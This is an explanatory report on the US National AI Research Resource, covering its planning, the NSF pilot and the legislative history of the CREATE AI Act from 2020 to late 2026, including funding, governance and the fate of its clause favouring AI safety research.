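# The CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

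## How the research resource was planned and built, 2020 to 2026

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, is a shared pool of computing power, data, AI models, software and training for US researchers and teachers outside the large technology companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, opened a trial version in January 2024 and is now turning it into a permanent program. The CREATE AI Act, a bill that would write the NAIRR into law, first came before Congress in July 2023 but had not passed by early December 2026. NSF has therefore built the current resource without the law its planners asked for, and with far less money than they asked for.

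The case for a shared pool rests mostly on cost. To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large body of data. At scale this takes many specialized chips running for weeks, and their processing power is known as compute. Google used nearly $1.5 million of compute on Meena, a chatbot it announced in early 2020, according to *National AI Research Resource* (2020), an appeal from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) by its leaders at the time, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li. The federal plan for the resource, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), includes estimates of about $50,000 to train a model with 110 million parameters and $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters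 in 2020. A university laboratory might cover $50,000 from a grant, but very few could spend $1.6 million on a single experiment.

Data is the other bottleneck, because industry and government control most of the large data sets. Etchemendy and Li suggested that researchers could use Medicare and Veterans Administration records, with privacy protections, to study how to improve care and cut its cost.

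An authorization is a law that creates a program or sets a ceiling on its funding, without providing any money. An appropriation is the law that provides the money, normally one year at a time. The amounts authorized and appropriated can differ widely. *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a fact sheet from the office of Senator Heinrich, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, put NSF's authorization under a 2020 AI law at $1 billion a year. In fiscal year 2023, NSF received $700 million for AI research.

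### From a university campaign to a federal task force

Etchemendy and Li first proposed a national research cloud in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). A cloud here is computing that people rent or borrow over the internet. Their institute persuaded the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress. In March 2020 it held the letter back because the signatories were dealing with the pandemic, and Etchemendy and Li published the argument under their own names. The universities sent the letter later, according to *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They asked only for a task force of academics, officials and people from industry to work out how to build such a cloud.

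Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* in the House that June, with one Republican and one Democratic colleague. Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman, who co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus, sponsored the Senate version. Amazon Web Services and Google, which both sell cloud computing, backed the proposal, as did Mozilla.

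Congress included the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. Section 5106 of the Act, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, ordered NSF to set up a task force in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It was to have 12 members, four each from federal agencies, universities and private organizations. The task force had to decide whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and then draw up a roadmap. The roadmap had to name an agency to run the resource and set out how to govern and secure it, get government data into it, protect privacy and civil rights, and sustain it with federal money and private partners.

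The same section legally defines the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students in all scientific fields access to compute, stored alongside public data sets that are ready for AI use, with suitable educational tools and user support. Congress had asked for a plan but had not authorized the resource itself, which the CREATE AI Act is meant to do.

### The plan of January 2023

OSTP and NSF appointed the members in June 2021. They included Li, one of the two people who had started the campaign. The other academics were Julia Lane of New York University, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Andrew Moore came from Google's cloud business, Oren Etzioni from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and Daniela Braga from the data company Defined.ai. Government members included Elham Tabassi of the National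 Institute of Standards and Technology and Frederick Streitz of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The group held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts before it reported.

The members recommended a federated resource, one that links computers and data that other organizations continue to run. Universities, federal laboratories and cloud companies would supply the computing, and researchers would reach all of it through one portal with a single login. A zone called NAIRR-Open would serve ordinary open science, while NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data. The main users would be researchers at US universities, nonprofits and government agencies, and at small companies that had already won certain federal research grants. Researchers at larger companies would get only limited access.

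Most of the difficulty lay in management. A single agency would have been the simplest owner, and the NAIRR Task Force granted that this would make responsibility clear, but it feared that such an agency would follow its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies fund. It proposed a division of labor instead:

- NSF would be the administrative home, with an office of 8 to 10 federal staff to oversee contracts. The members chose NSF by majority, not unanimously.
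- A Steering Committee of senior officials from the agencies with a stake in AI research would set the strategy and decide which computers and data sets came in.
- A nongovernmental Operating Entity would do the daily work of running the portal, sharing out computing time, training users and setting security rules.
- Four advisory boards would counsel the Operating Entity on science, technology, ethics and users' needs, and an outside evaluator would check the results.

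Funding was to be divided the same way, with Congress appropriating money to NSF for the Operating Entity and separately to several agencies for the computing. This spread the cost, but it also meant that the plan could work only if several appropriations arrived at about the same time.

The Task Force planned four phases. In the first year, Congress would authorize and fund the NAIRR, the agencies would form the Steering Committee, and NSF would choose the Operating Entity. The Operating Entity would then hire staff, write its policies and help select the first suppliers. It would open a basic service within nine months of its award and no more than 21 months after the program began. The NAIRR would be fully operational by the fourth year, with at least 18 suppliers and a new round of awards every two years, replacing about a third of the equipment each time.

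Under the plan, the NAIRR would initially offer 48 to 60 million hours a year on servers with four graphics chips each, the kind used for most AI work. This would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each. Alternatively, it could serve half as many people and still let up to 40 teams a year work on a problem the size of GPT-3. At full strength, the capacity would triple to serve 150,000 people.

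For all this the Task Force asked for about $2.6 billion over six years.

| | Resource providers | Operating Entity | Outside evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $375 million | $70 million | $5 million | $450 million |
| Each of years 2 to 6 | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| Six-year total | $2.25 billion | $370 million | $30 million | about $2.6 billion |

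The first column shows spending on computers, data and training services, in rounds of $750 million every two years. Each supplier could receive up to $200 million, with roughly $90 million to buy equipment and $110 million to run it for six years. Of the Operating Entity's $60 million a year, $15 million would go to training and user support and $10 million to the portal and connecting suppliers to it.

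To reach these figures, the members started from one agency's spending on advanced computing between fiscal years 2016 and 2021. After adjusting for oversubscription of about 125 percent, they found that about 19,000 users would have needed over $1 billion, or about $53 million per thousand users. They then assumed that the AI field would keep growing. The estimate is rougher than it looks in the table, because at $53 million per thousand users, $2.25 billion covers about 42,000 users, far fewer than 150,000. The larger target presumably depends on cheaper hardware, or on students who use much less computing than working researchers do.

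### The pilot

The Task Force had also offered a faster option, in which NSF could give researchers small-scale access to existing computers during the four phases, then wind this pilot down once the full NAIRR opened. Congress did not pass the authorization, and the pilot went ahead without the full NAIRR.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions about AI. One of them gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot in January*. Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's cyberinfrastructure office, told reporters that the pilot was "initially going to be modest" and called it a proof of concept. NSF met the deadline and launched the pilot on January 24, 2024.

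Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations joined at the start, by the count in NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. NSF and the Department of Energy offered time on supercomputers that they already funded, as Taylor (2024) reported in *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*. The NSF machines included Delta, Frontera, Bridges-2, Expanse and Anvil. Outside partners gave in kind, which means that they donated computing time, models or services instead of money. Only a few put a dollar value on it:

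- NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, pledged $30 million over two years. Of this, $24 million was computing on its own DGX platform, according to IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers*.
- Microsoft gave $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud.
- OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for the use of its models, and reserved them for work on AI safety and the effects of AI on society, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.
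- Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking AI experiments, gave free licenses.

NSF's *NAIRR Pilot* slides also list Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Intel, Meta and Palantir as partners, along with nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* put expected federal support at tens of millions of dollars over two years, with a similar amount from the private sector. Even at the high end of that range, the total would be well below the $890 million that the Task Force had wanted for the first two years.

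Researchers start at the pilot's website. Open data sets and open models are available without an application, but supercomputer time and access to some companies' models require one. Reviewers check that each proposal answers the current call and then try to match it with a suitable machine or service, as Nextgov described in *NSF launches AI resource pilot to spur US innovation* (2024). Successful applicants receive computing but no cash, so they need other funding to pay staff and students.

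Donated computing also has to be set up before researchers can use it. NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a separate grant to set up a dedicated system on NVIDIA's cloud for each research group with a pilot award, according to Bruch (2024), who writes for the center. The center's staff also had to monitor performance and work out how best to run each kind of project.

NSF limited the new resource's opening round to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and offered only a few federal systems for it, as Stanford Research Computing told the university's researchers. Michael Littman, who headed the NSF division that covers AI, told IAPP that the reason for this focus was that, with enough data and computing power, academics could run larger tests of ways to remove a model's problematic behaviors and try out new theories of training. This work is hard to do on a small machine because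 the behaviors may not appear in a small model.

NSF expected to support 25 to 50 projects at first and hoped to reach 400 in time, according to Axios' *NSF launches AI research hub* (2024). It passed 400 in 2025, when it counted more than 400 research teams, 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners. By September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects and thousands of "innovators and students". The San Diego center counted about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states for the same period, and its higher figure probably includes people who used the pilot to teach. These counts show widespread demand, but they are weaker evidence about supply. A project can be anything from a few hours on one server to months on a supercomputer, and NSF's September announcement did not include totals for computing time awarded or applications refused.

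### After the order: 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. A new order, reproduced in the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required officials to review what agencies had done under the old one and to write an AI action plan within 180 days.

The pilot survived, probably because an executive order only tells an agency how to use powers and money it already has. The revocation removed the instruction to run a pilot, but NSF still had its supercomputers, its partners and its duty under the 2020 Act to fund AI research, and nothing required it to stop. A hearing paper from the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) traced the pilot to the 2020 Act, which dates from Trump's first term, and that connection probably helped too.

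The action plan came out in July 2025 and gave the NAIRR a place in the new administration's policy. It recommended laying the foundations for "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations" to connect researchers and educators with AI resources, partly through private companies, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) science policy news service. It tied the NAIRR to open-source and open-weight models, whose code or parameters anyone can download, on the ground that academic research depends on them. It also proposed improving the financial market for large-scale computing, which it described as "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups". Soon afterwards, NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, promised a "next phase".

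In 2023 the Task Force listed four goals for the resource: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. The 2026 program's four goals are similar, but the second is now to expand and train the AI workforce, and diversity is no longer on the list. The last goal still relates to safety but is worded more technically, referring to interpretability (the study of how models work inside), security and trust.

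NSF had planned the pilot to last two years, to January 2026. In 2025 it invited bids to run a NAIRR Operations Center, which it described as a first step from pilot to lasting national program. In September 2026 it announced the winner, the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego, which leads the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. The award is $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Both universities had had a member on the Task Force. Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego center, is in charge. His team has to coordinate the suppliers, build and run a single national portal, train and support users, collect their feedback, and move the useful parts of the pilot into the permanent service.

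The center takes on much of the job that the Task Force designed for its Operating Entity, but its award averages $7 million a year, against the planned $60 million. The money covers operation, management and coordination, and excludes research and the purchase of infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for bids. The center can make existing resources easier to find and use, but any increase in supply depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

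Some new computing capacity may come from the states. On August 4, 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies would jointly expand access to computing and train people to use it. NSF presented the hubs as a response to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July 2026 report by Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. NSF also awarded $83 million in 2026 for data systems for AI-driven science, and the Operations Center will connect its users to them.

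The center, the hubs and the data systems total $218 million, about a twelfth of what the Task Force asked for. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the federal supercomputers and the companies' donations, and because the hubs and data systems also serve other purposes.

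## The bill of 2023 and why it lapsed

The first step in the Task Force's timetable was an act of Congress. On July 27, 2023, six months after the plan came out, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced S. 2714, the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act. Two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, co-sponsored it, as did Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. Anna Eshoo, who had sponsored the task force bill in 2020, introduced an identical House bill, H.R. 5077, the next day. Her co-sponsors were Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte, both Republicans, and Don Beyer, a Democrat.

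Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, but their versions differed on money, control and safety research. Neither chamber held a floor vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

### Who would run the resource

Senator Heinrich's bill gave NSF one year from enactment to establish the NAIRR and closely followed the Task Force's recommendations on how to govern it. The director of OSTP would chair a Steering Subcommittee of federal agencies and pick its members from the interagency committee that already coordinated AI research. The subcommittee would approve the operating plan, request the budget, set performance measures and evaluate the NAIRR against them at least once a year. Each member agency could also contribute computing, data or money to the NAIRR.

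Below it, NSF would set up a Program Management Office with at least three full-time staff, although the Task Force had wanted 8 to 10. This office would hold an open competition to choose the Operating Entity, the nongovernmental body that would do the daily work. If that body did badly in an annual review, NSF would have to end the agreement and choose a replacement.

The bill would have put a White House office above NSF, the agency that would do most of the work. NSF could not have settled an operating plan alone, but the other agencies would have had a say in a resource they were expected to help pay for.

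The NAIRR had to offer at least four kinds of resource:

- Computing, both on government-funded machines and through commercial clouds, with open-source software and an interface through which researchers could query AI models.
- Data, including curated data sets and a commons where researchers could share data, code and models. Officials would also explore how to open federal statistics to users.
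- Education, from training materials and technical support to outreach for groups historically underrepresented in science and engineering.
- Testbeds, which are facilities where researchers can measure and compare AI systems.

All four depended on available appropriations, and the bill did not name a sum.

### One applicant's path

A hypothetical ten-person company in Iowa writes software to spot crop disease in drone photographs. A few years ago it won a grant from the Department of Agriculture under the Small Business Innovation Research program, which sets aside federal research money for small firms.

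To qualify under the bill, a company had to be based in the United States and meet the federal definition of a small business. Regulators normally count a firm's affiliates when they measure its size, but the bill set that rule aside, so a startup controlled by an investment fund would probably still have qualified. The company also had to have received money from a federal agency. An old grant would have counted, since the bill set no time limit and did not require the grant to concern AI.

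The bill would have given access to individuals. A researcher at the company could have applied if based in the United States, but not if employed by, or acting for, a country on a list in defense law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The application would then have gone through a review of privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and security.

If it succeeded, the researcher would start in a free tier. The bill required the Operating Entity to offer this tier but set no minimum size for it, and the tier's actual size would depend on appropriations, costs and demand. Beyond that tier, the company might have to pay cost-based charges, possibly at a different rate from a university. It would also have to meet security rules consistent with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, and riskier uses could face stricter tiers. A 2021 presidential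 memorandum on protecting federally funded research would apply too.

A competitor without federal funding would have been excluded unless NSF and OSTP agreed to admit a new category of user. Joining a consortium would not have helped, because every member would have had to qualify separately. The same rule would have applied to Google or Meta. Universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and federally funded research centers would have faced no such funding test, and staff at the agencies and centers could also have applied based on a "demonstrable mission-need".

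### The clause on safety research

For AI safety, the most important part of the bill was a short clause on who would get computing time. It had three requirements:

- When deciding on access, the managers had to consider how far a project dealt with privacy, ethics, civil rights and civil liberties, safety, security, risk mitigation or the trustworthiness of AI systems.
- They had to give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects with one of these topics as their primary focus.
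- Whenever demand exceeded supply, they had to give such projects priority in ranking applications.

The priority rule might have mattered more than the reserved share, because the bill did not define "significant" and NSF could have satisfied that requirement with 10 percent or 50. Shared research computers tend to get more requests for time than they can meet, and the Task Force had adjusted its cost estimate for this, so the priority rule would probably have applied in most years. A team studying whether chatbots leak medical records would then have ranked ahead of a team trying to make the same chatbots faster.

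The list of topics was also open-ended. Its last item was "other topics that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest", and the Iowa company could argue that healthy crops are in the public interest. Almost anyone working on medicine, energy or education could make a similar argument. Under a generous reading, the clause would have protected public-interest research in general and given safety research no particular advantage. The clause also covered only computing, not access to data or training.

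A separate provision required the managers to review applications and audit the research on much the same list of topics. This screening applied to every project and could stop a harmful one, but it did not direct any computing toward safety research.

### Two committees, two texts

The Senate Commerce Committee took up the bill on July 31, 2024, a year after its introduction, and approved a substitute that replaced the whole text. The House Science Committee followed on September 11, at a markup of nine AI bills. Its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, argued that the nine bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements" and told the committee that authorizing the NAIRR would ensure that the pilot's research could continue. The committee also adopted a substitute, written by its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California. Hendrix (2024) reported in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House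 Science, Space and Technology Committee* that the committee then approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

| | As introduced, July 2023 | Senate committee, July 2024 | House committee, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Subcommittee | OSTP chairs; approves the operating plan | None | Three co-chairs; advises on the operating plan |
| When NSF must establish the NAIRR | Within one year | Within one year | If NSF judges the pilot a success and money is available |
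| Computing reserved for safety and similar topics | "A significant percentage" | None | None |
| Priority for those topics when computing is short | Required | None | Optional |
| Authorized funding | No sum | No sum | $430 million a year, 2025 to 2030 |

Both committees gave NSF more power. In the Senate committee's version of Senator Heinrich's bill, the Program Management Office took over the operating plan, the budget and the performance measures, and only had to consult other agencies on some of them. This was simpler, but it removed both the subcommittee and the explicit permission for each agency to give the Operating Entity resources or money. The Task Force's plan had relied on several agencies paying for the computing.

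*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (Lofgren, 2024) kept the subcommittee but weakened it. The directors of OSTP and NSF would chair it with a different member agency each year. It would review the operating plan and budget, whereas the original bill had it approving the plan and requesting the budget.

Her larger change was to have NSF establish the NAIRR only if the agency's director found that the pilot, then less than eight months old, was successful. Lofgren did not define success or set a deadline for the decision. Since NSF ran the pilot, a director who wanted the permanent resource could easily have found it successful, but a reluctant director could have blocked the resource by never making the decision.

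On safety research, the Senate committee went further than the House by deleting the whole clause on computing time, including the duty to consider safety when deciding on access, though it kept the review and audit of projects. The House substitute dropped the reserved share and made the other two requirements optional by changing "shall" to "may". The two versions differed less in practice than in wording, because an agency that ranks research proposals can usually favor some topics without a legal requirement to do so. The House wording would have given NSF clear legal authority to favor safety research. But under either version, a director with no interest in safety research could have ignored it when allocating computing time, which the 2023 bill would not have allowed.

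Some of the smaller changes affected openness. Both committees cut the introduced bill's requirement for guidance on scientific integrity, which included a way for anyone to report violations anonymously. They also made the advisory committees optional. The Senate committee removed those committees' exemption from the federal law on open advisory meetings and asked for an annual list of projects with details of their public value. It also wanted policies to encourage users to release as open source any software they developed with NAIRR resources. Lofgren added outreach to schools, with priority for rural areas and other underrepresented groups, and told NSF to seek donated resources from industry and other partners.

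### The $430 million authorization

Only the House substitute specified an amount. It would have authorized $430 million a year for fiscal years 2025 through 2030, or $2.58 billion in total. The Task Force's yearly figures add up to $2.65 billion over six years, so the committee had endorsed about 97 percent of the request.

Lofgren's text, however, authorized the whole amount for NSF instead of spreading it across several agencies. The NAIRR would no longer have needed several appropriations at once, but the entire program would have depended on one agency's budget. The $430 million a year equals more than 60 percent of what NSF received for all its AI research in fiscal year 2023.

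Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) pointed out. NSF's AI funding had already fallen short of its authorization in 2023, so a shortfall was likely here too. The Senate text left the amount to later budget negotiations.

### The last weeks of 2024

The bill's sponsors now needed floor time or a larger bill to attach it to. Congress has to pass year-end defense and spending bills, so lawmakers often add unrelated measures to them. In the November elections Republicans won the presidency and the Senate and held the House, which changed the bargaining over what those bills would include.

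A week after the election, Axios counted 24 legislative days left and called the defense bill the only driving force for action on AI. It put the CREATE AI Act among the top contenders for inclusion. But it said Republicans had little reason to make deals with Democrats when they could wait for full control, and Democrats were more concerned with confirming President Biden's judicial nominees.

The CREATE AI Act was competing with other AI bills for a place. According to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, members of both parties were optimistic about a bill to make the U.S. AI Safety Institute permanent. The Biden administration had created the institute, which studied and tested AI systems, without a law specifically authorizing it. In early December, *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024), from the startup lobbying group Engine, listed the CREATE AI Act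 among the measures that seemed likely to be left out.

The final defense bill, which the armed services committees released on December 7, did not include the CREATE AI Act, as the law firm K&L Gates noted in *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). The bill ran to more than 1,800 pages, and its AI provisions mostly concerned the military. The House passed it on December 11, and the Senate passed it 85 to 14 a week later.

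That left the spending bill, whose first version, released on December 17, contained several technology measures, including a ban on sexual deepfakes and limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Two days later House Republicans produced a second version, which President-elect Donald Trump endorsed. Axios reported that this version dropped the measures on AI and China. On December 20 the consultancy FGS Global (2024) judged that Congress was unlikely to consider the CREATE AI Act before the session ended.

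The Senate Commerce Committee sent its version to the full Senate on December 17, four and a half months after approving it. According to the official record on GovInfo, the committee did not include a written report, which normally explains a bill and estimates its cost. The record lists no cost estimate either. The bill became number 721 on the Senate's calendar with 17 days of the Congress left. The House bill had not moved since September, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023).

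### Why it failed

The best-documented reason the bill lapsed is timing. The Senate committee took a year to act, the House committee acted eight weeks before an election, and the defense bill then went ahead without the CREATE AI Act. Axios's political explanation rests on weaker evidence, since its reporters were predicting how Republicans would behave, but it fits what happened. Trump's promise to repeal Executive Order 14110, which K&L Gates also mentioned, may have been a third factor. The pilot was based on that order, and the House substitute referred to it by name, so Republicans had another reason to put off the subject until they were in charge.

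Disagreement between the committees is another plausible cause. To merge their texts, negotiators would have had to settle who controlled the NAIRR, whether it depended on the pilot's success and how much money to authorize. The same two committees were also having trouble with a bill to renew the national quantum research program. An industry source told Axios that the bill had the votes in the House but was stuck in Senate Commerce, where industry had not seen any language that could be reconciled with the House's. This does not show that talks on the CREATE AI Act broke down in the same way.

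The $2.58 billion cost probably mattered less than it seems. Negotiators who objected to the sum could have accepted the Senate text, which created the same resource without authorizing a specific amount.

Outright opposition to the NAIRR is also hard to find. Lucas spoke for the bill, and both committees approved it. But although the bill was bipartisan, few Republicans co-sponsored it. AIP counted only 12 Republicans among its 68 House co-sponsors, even though Republicans controlled the chamber. A voice vote also does not show how many members had doubts. Most members probably found the bill acceptable but not urgent, and such bills often fail to pass in the last weeks of a session. Other bipartisan AI bills failed at the same time. FGS Global's list of bills that would need reintroduction also included the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate bill for the AI Safety Institute.

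Eshoo retired at the end of that Congress, so the House bill also needed a new lead sponsor.

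## The bill's return, 2025 to December 2026

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-sponsored Eshoo's bill, took over as lead sponsor in the House and introduced H.R. 2385 with Don Beyer on March 26, 2025. The House Science Committee approved a much shorter version in June 2026 with no votes against, but neither chamber had passed the bill by early December.

### Donations in place of a budget

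The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) mostly repeats the 2023 text, including the Steering Subcommittee, the one-year deadline and the share of computing reserved for safety and similar topics. It removes civil rights and civil liberties from that list of topics, though both still appear in the heading above it.

The main addition is a one-sentence section on funding. It would let the NAIRR accept cash, services and personal property (in law, movable goods such as servers) from the private sector. The 2023 text already let managers accept donated computing and data, so the main change was the cash. The section sets no limit on the size of a gift and no rules on what a donor may ask for in return. Managers would have to publish the categories of sources but not the donors' names.

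The sponsors argued that donations would let the NAIRR work "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure", as Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* reported. The Trump administration was cutting spending across federal agencies at the time, and it would have been hard to win support for a bill costing $2.58 billion.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents university computer science departments and research laboratories. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*, it warned that if Congress appropriated nothing, NSF would have to pay for the NAIRR with money from its other work while facing cuts to its own budget and staff. CRA doubted that companies would make up the difference and asked whether it would be prudent to run the program without federal support.

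The bill's wording largely supports this worry. It required NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year and staff an office for it regardless of appropriations; only the minimum list of resources depended on funding. NSF could therefore have complied by setting up a very small NAIRR. The pilot's record on donations is not encouraging either. The largest pledges with a stated value, from NVIDIA and Microsoft, totaled $50 million, or about 12 percent of what the House committee's 2024 text would have authorized for a single year.

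CRA also objected that the new bill named no sum, although the 2023 bill had not named one either.

### The Senate's shorter bill

The four senators behind the 2023 bill reintroduced it on April 29, 2026, as S. 4441. Todd Young, whose party now held the majority, replaced Martin Heinrich as lead sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) keeps the one-year deadline and does not depend on the pilot's success, but it cuts most of the administrative structure, including the Steering Subcommittee and the single Operating Entity. A Program Management Office inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure would run the NAIRR and could assign tasks to one or more nongovernmental organizations "as needed".

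The bill would also open the NAIRR to more users. Congress and the agencies of the legislative and judicial branches could apply. The directors of NSF and OSTP could jointly admit any single organization, such as one large technology company, whereas the earlier texts let them add only whole categories. The organization would not have to be based in the United States, but its researchers would.

The senators left out both an authorized sum and the House bill's section on cash gifts. Under their bill, NSF could keep the fees it charged users and spend them without a further appropriation. Senator Martin Heinrich had earlier put $30 million for the NAIRR into a fiscal 2025 spending bill, according to his office's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. That is 7 percent of the $430 million a year in the 2024 House text, and it may be a better guide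 to what appropriators would consider.

The same press release seems to describe the older bill. It lists four goals for the NAIRR, including the development of safe and trustworthy AI, access for underrepresented groups, and the testing of AI systems. None of these is among the two goals in S. 4441, which are to advance AI research, including research that uses AI, and to develop the workforce's AI skills. The bill would not require safety or ethics reviews of projects, and it reserves no computing for safety research.

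### What the House committee approved

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee took up ten bills on AI and data centers. It adopted Obernolte's substitute for H.R. 2385 by voice vote, then approved the bill 29 to 0. The substitute replaced the whole text, though the committee summarized it as making "conforming and technical changes". It dropped the Steering Subcommittee, the reserved computing for safety research, and the section on cash donations that the sponsors had promoted a year earlier.

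The new text most closely resembles the version the same committee approved in 2024, but it gives NSF fewer duties and no guaranteed funding.

| | House committee, September 2024 | House committee, June 2026 | S. 4441, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must establish the NAIRR | If it judges the pilot a success and money is available | If it judges the pilot a success | Within one year |
| Steering Subcommittee | Three co-chairs; advises | None | None |
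| Operating Entity | Required | Optional | None; NSF may delegate tasks |
| Minimum list of resources | Detailed | One line | One line |
| Priority for safety research when computing is short | Optional | None | None |
| Advisory boards | Optional | None | One, for NSF's whole computing office |
| Authorized funding | $430 million a year | No sum | No sum |

**The pilot condition.** The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) still makes the NAIRR depend on the success of the pilot "as directed in Executive Order 14110", which President Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. The reference probably does no legal harm, since a revoked order can still identify the program it started, but it leaves some doubt about whether the pilot's record after January 2025 counts. As in 2024, the text neither defines success nor sets a deadline for finding that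 the pilot succeeded. It drops the words that made the duty to establish the NAIRR subject to appropriations, though a director without the money could still delay the finding.

The 2026 text changes "shall" to "may", making it optional for NSF to appoint an Operating Entity, which the 2024 text required. The change would spare NSF from reopening the arrangement it made in September 2026, when it gave the operations center to two public universities that might not count as nongovernmental on a strict reading. But the bill assigns the portal, user training and annual public reports to the Operating Entity, so if NSF never appointed one, the bill would not clearly require anyone to do those jobs.

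With the Steering Subcommittee gone, NSF would coordinate with the existing interagency committee on AI, and each agency on that committee could give the NAIRR resources or money. The Secretary of Energy would have to support the NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate", and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a similar duty. The agencies could still legally share the funding of the NAIRR, as the Task Force wanted, but they would have no body in which to agree on who pays for what.

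**Safety and ethics.** The 2024 text listed safe AI systems and the testing of AI systems among the NAIRR's purposes. The new text lists research, workforce skills and research capacity. NSF would still have to set policies on ethics, privacy, safety and civil rights and review the NAIRR's resources for such concerns "pursuant to section 5603", but that section covers only eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security. The drafters seem to have deleted the review procedure and forgotten to remove the reference to it. NSF could create its own procedure, but the bill would not require it to screen applications or audit the research. New users would still get training on safety and ethics.

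The bill would require NSF to ensure that staff "hired and managed under this subsection" are citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents. Read literally, the rule applies to nobody, because that subsection contains only this restriction and the hiring power is in the one before it. The rule is probably meant to cover the Operating Entity's staff. If so, supercomputing centers could not assign engineers on temporary visas to work on the NAIRR. Students and researchers on visas could still use it.

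**Foreign campuses.** The bill's most disruptive sentence may be this eligibility rule: "A qualified entity may not operate within a foreign country of concern." The term "foreign country of concern" comes from a 2022 research law and covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus any country the State Department adds. The new rule applies to institutions, while the 2023 bill excluded individuals who worked for such a country's government.

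New York University, for example, has a campus in Shanghai. It would pass the first two tests because it is a university based in the United States. The bill does not define "operate", but if running the Shanghai campus counts as operating in China, the university would fail the third test. Researchers qualify only through their institution and the bill has no waiver, so a biologist in Manhattan who had never been to Shanghai would then lose access too.

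This reading is literal, and NSF could adopt a narrower one. It might treat a separately incorporated campus as a different entity, or decide that the sentence only forbids using the NAIRR from inside China. The literal reading would also exclude the State Department, a federal agency with an embassy in Beijing, which the drafters presumably did not intend. Still, a university's lawyers would want the sentence fixed rather than rely on NSF to read it narrowly.

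The committee made one change to Obernolte's text, adopting by voice vote an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. According to the committee's one-line summary, the amendment ensures that the NAIRR's resources are interoperable, meaning they can work together. This matters in a federated system because a researcher may have to move data and code from a university supercomputer to a company's cloud. The 2024 text had called for interoperability standards for data repositories, but the substitute had dropped them.

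Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte told the committee that advanced research might end up happening only inside large companies as computing needs grew. The same day, members approved $20 million a year for the federal center that tests AI systems. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise that to $100 million, which is still far less than the NAIRR would need, and said the right figure should be clearer by the time of a floor vote.

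### Larger bills that might carry it

CRA had predicted in 2025 that the bill would need a broader package to advance. Obernolte helped to write two.

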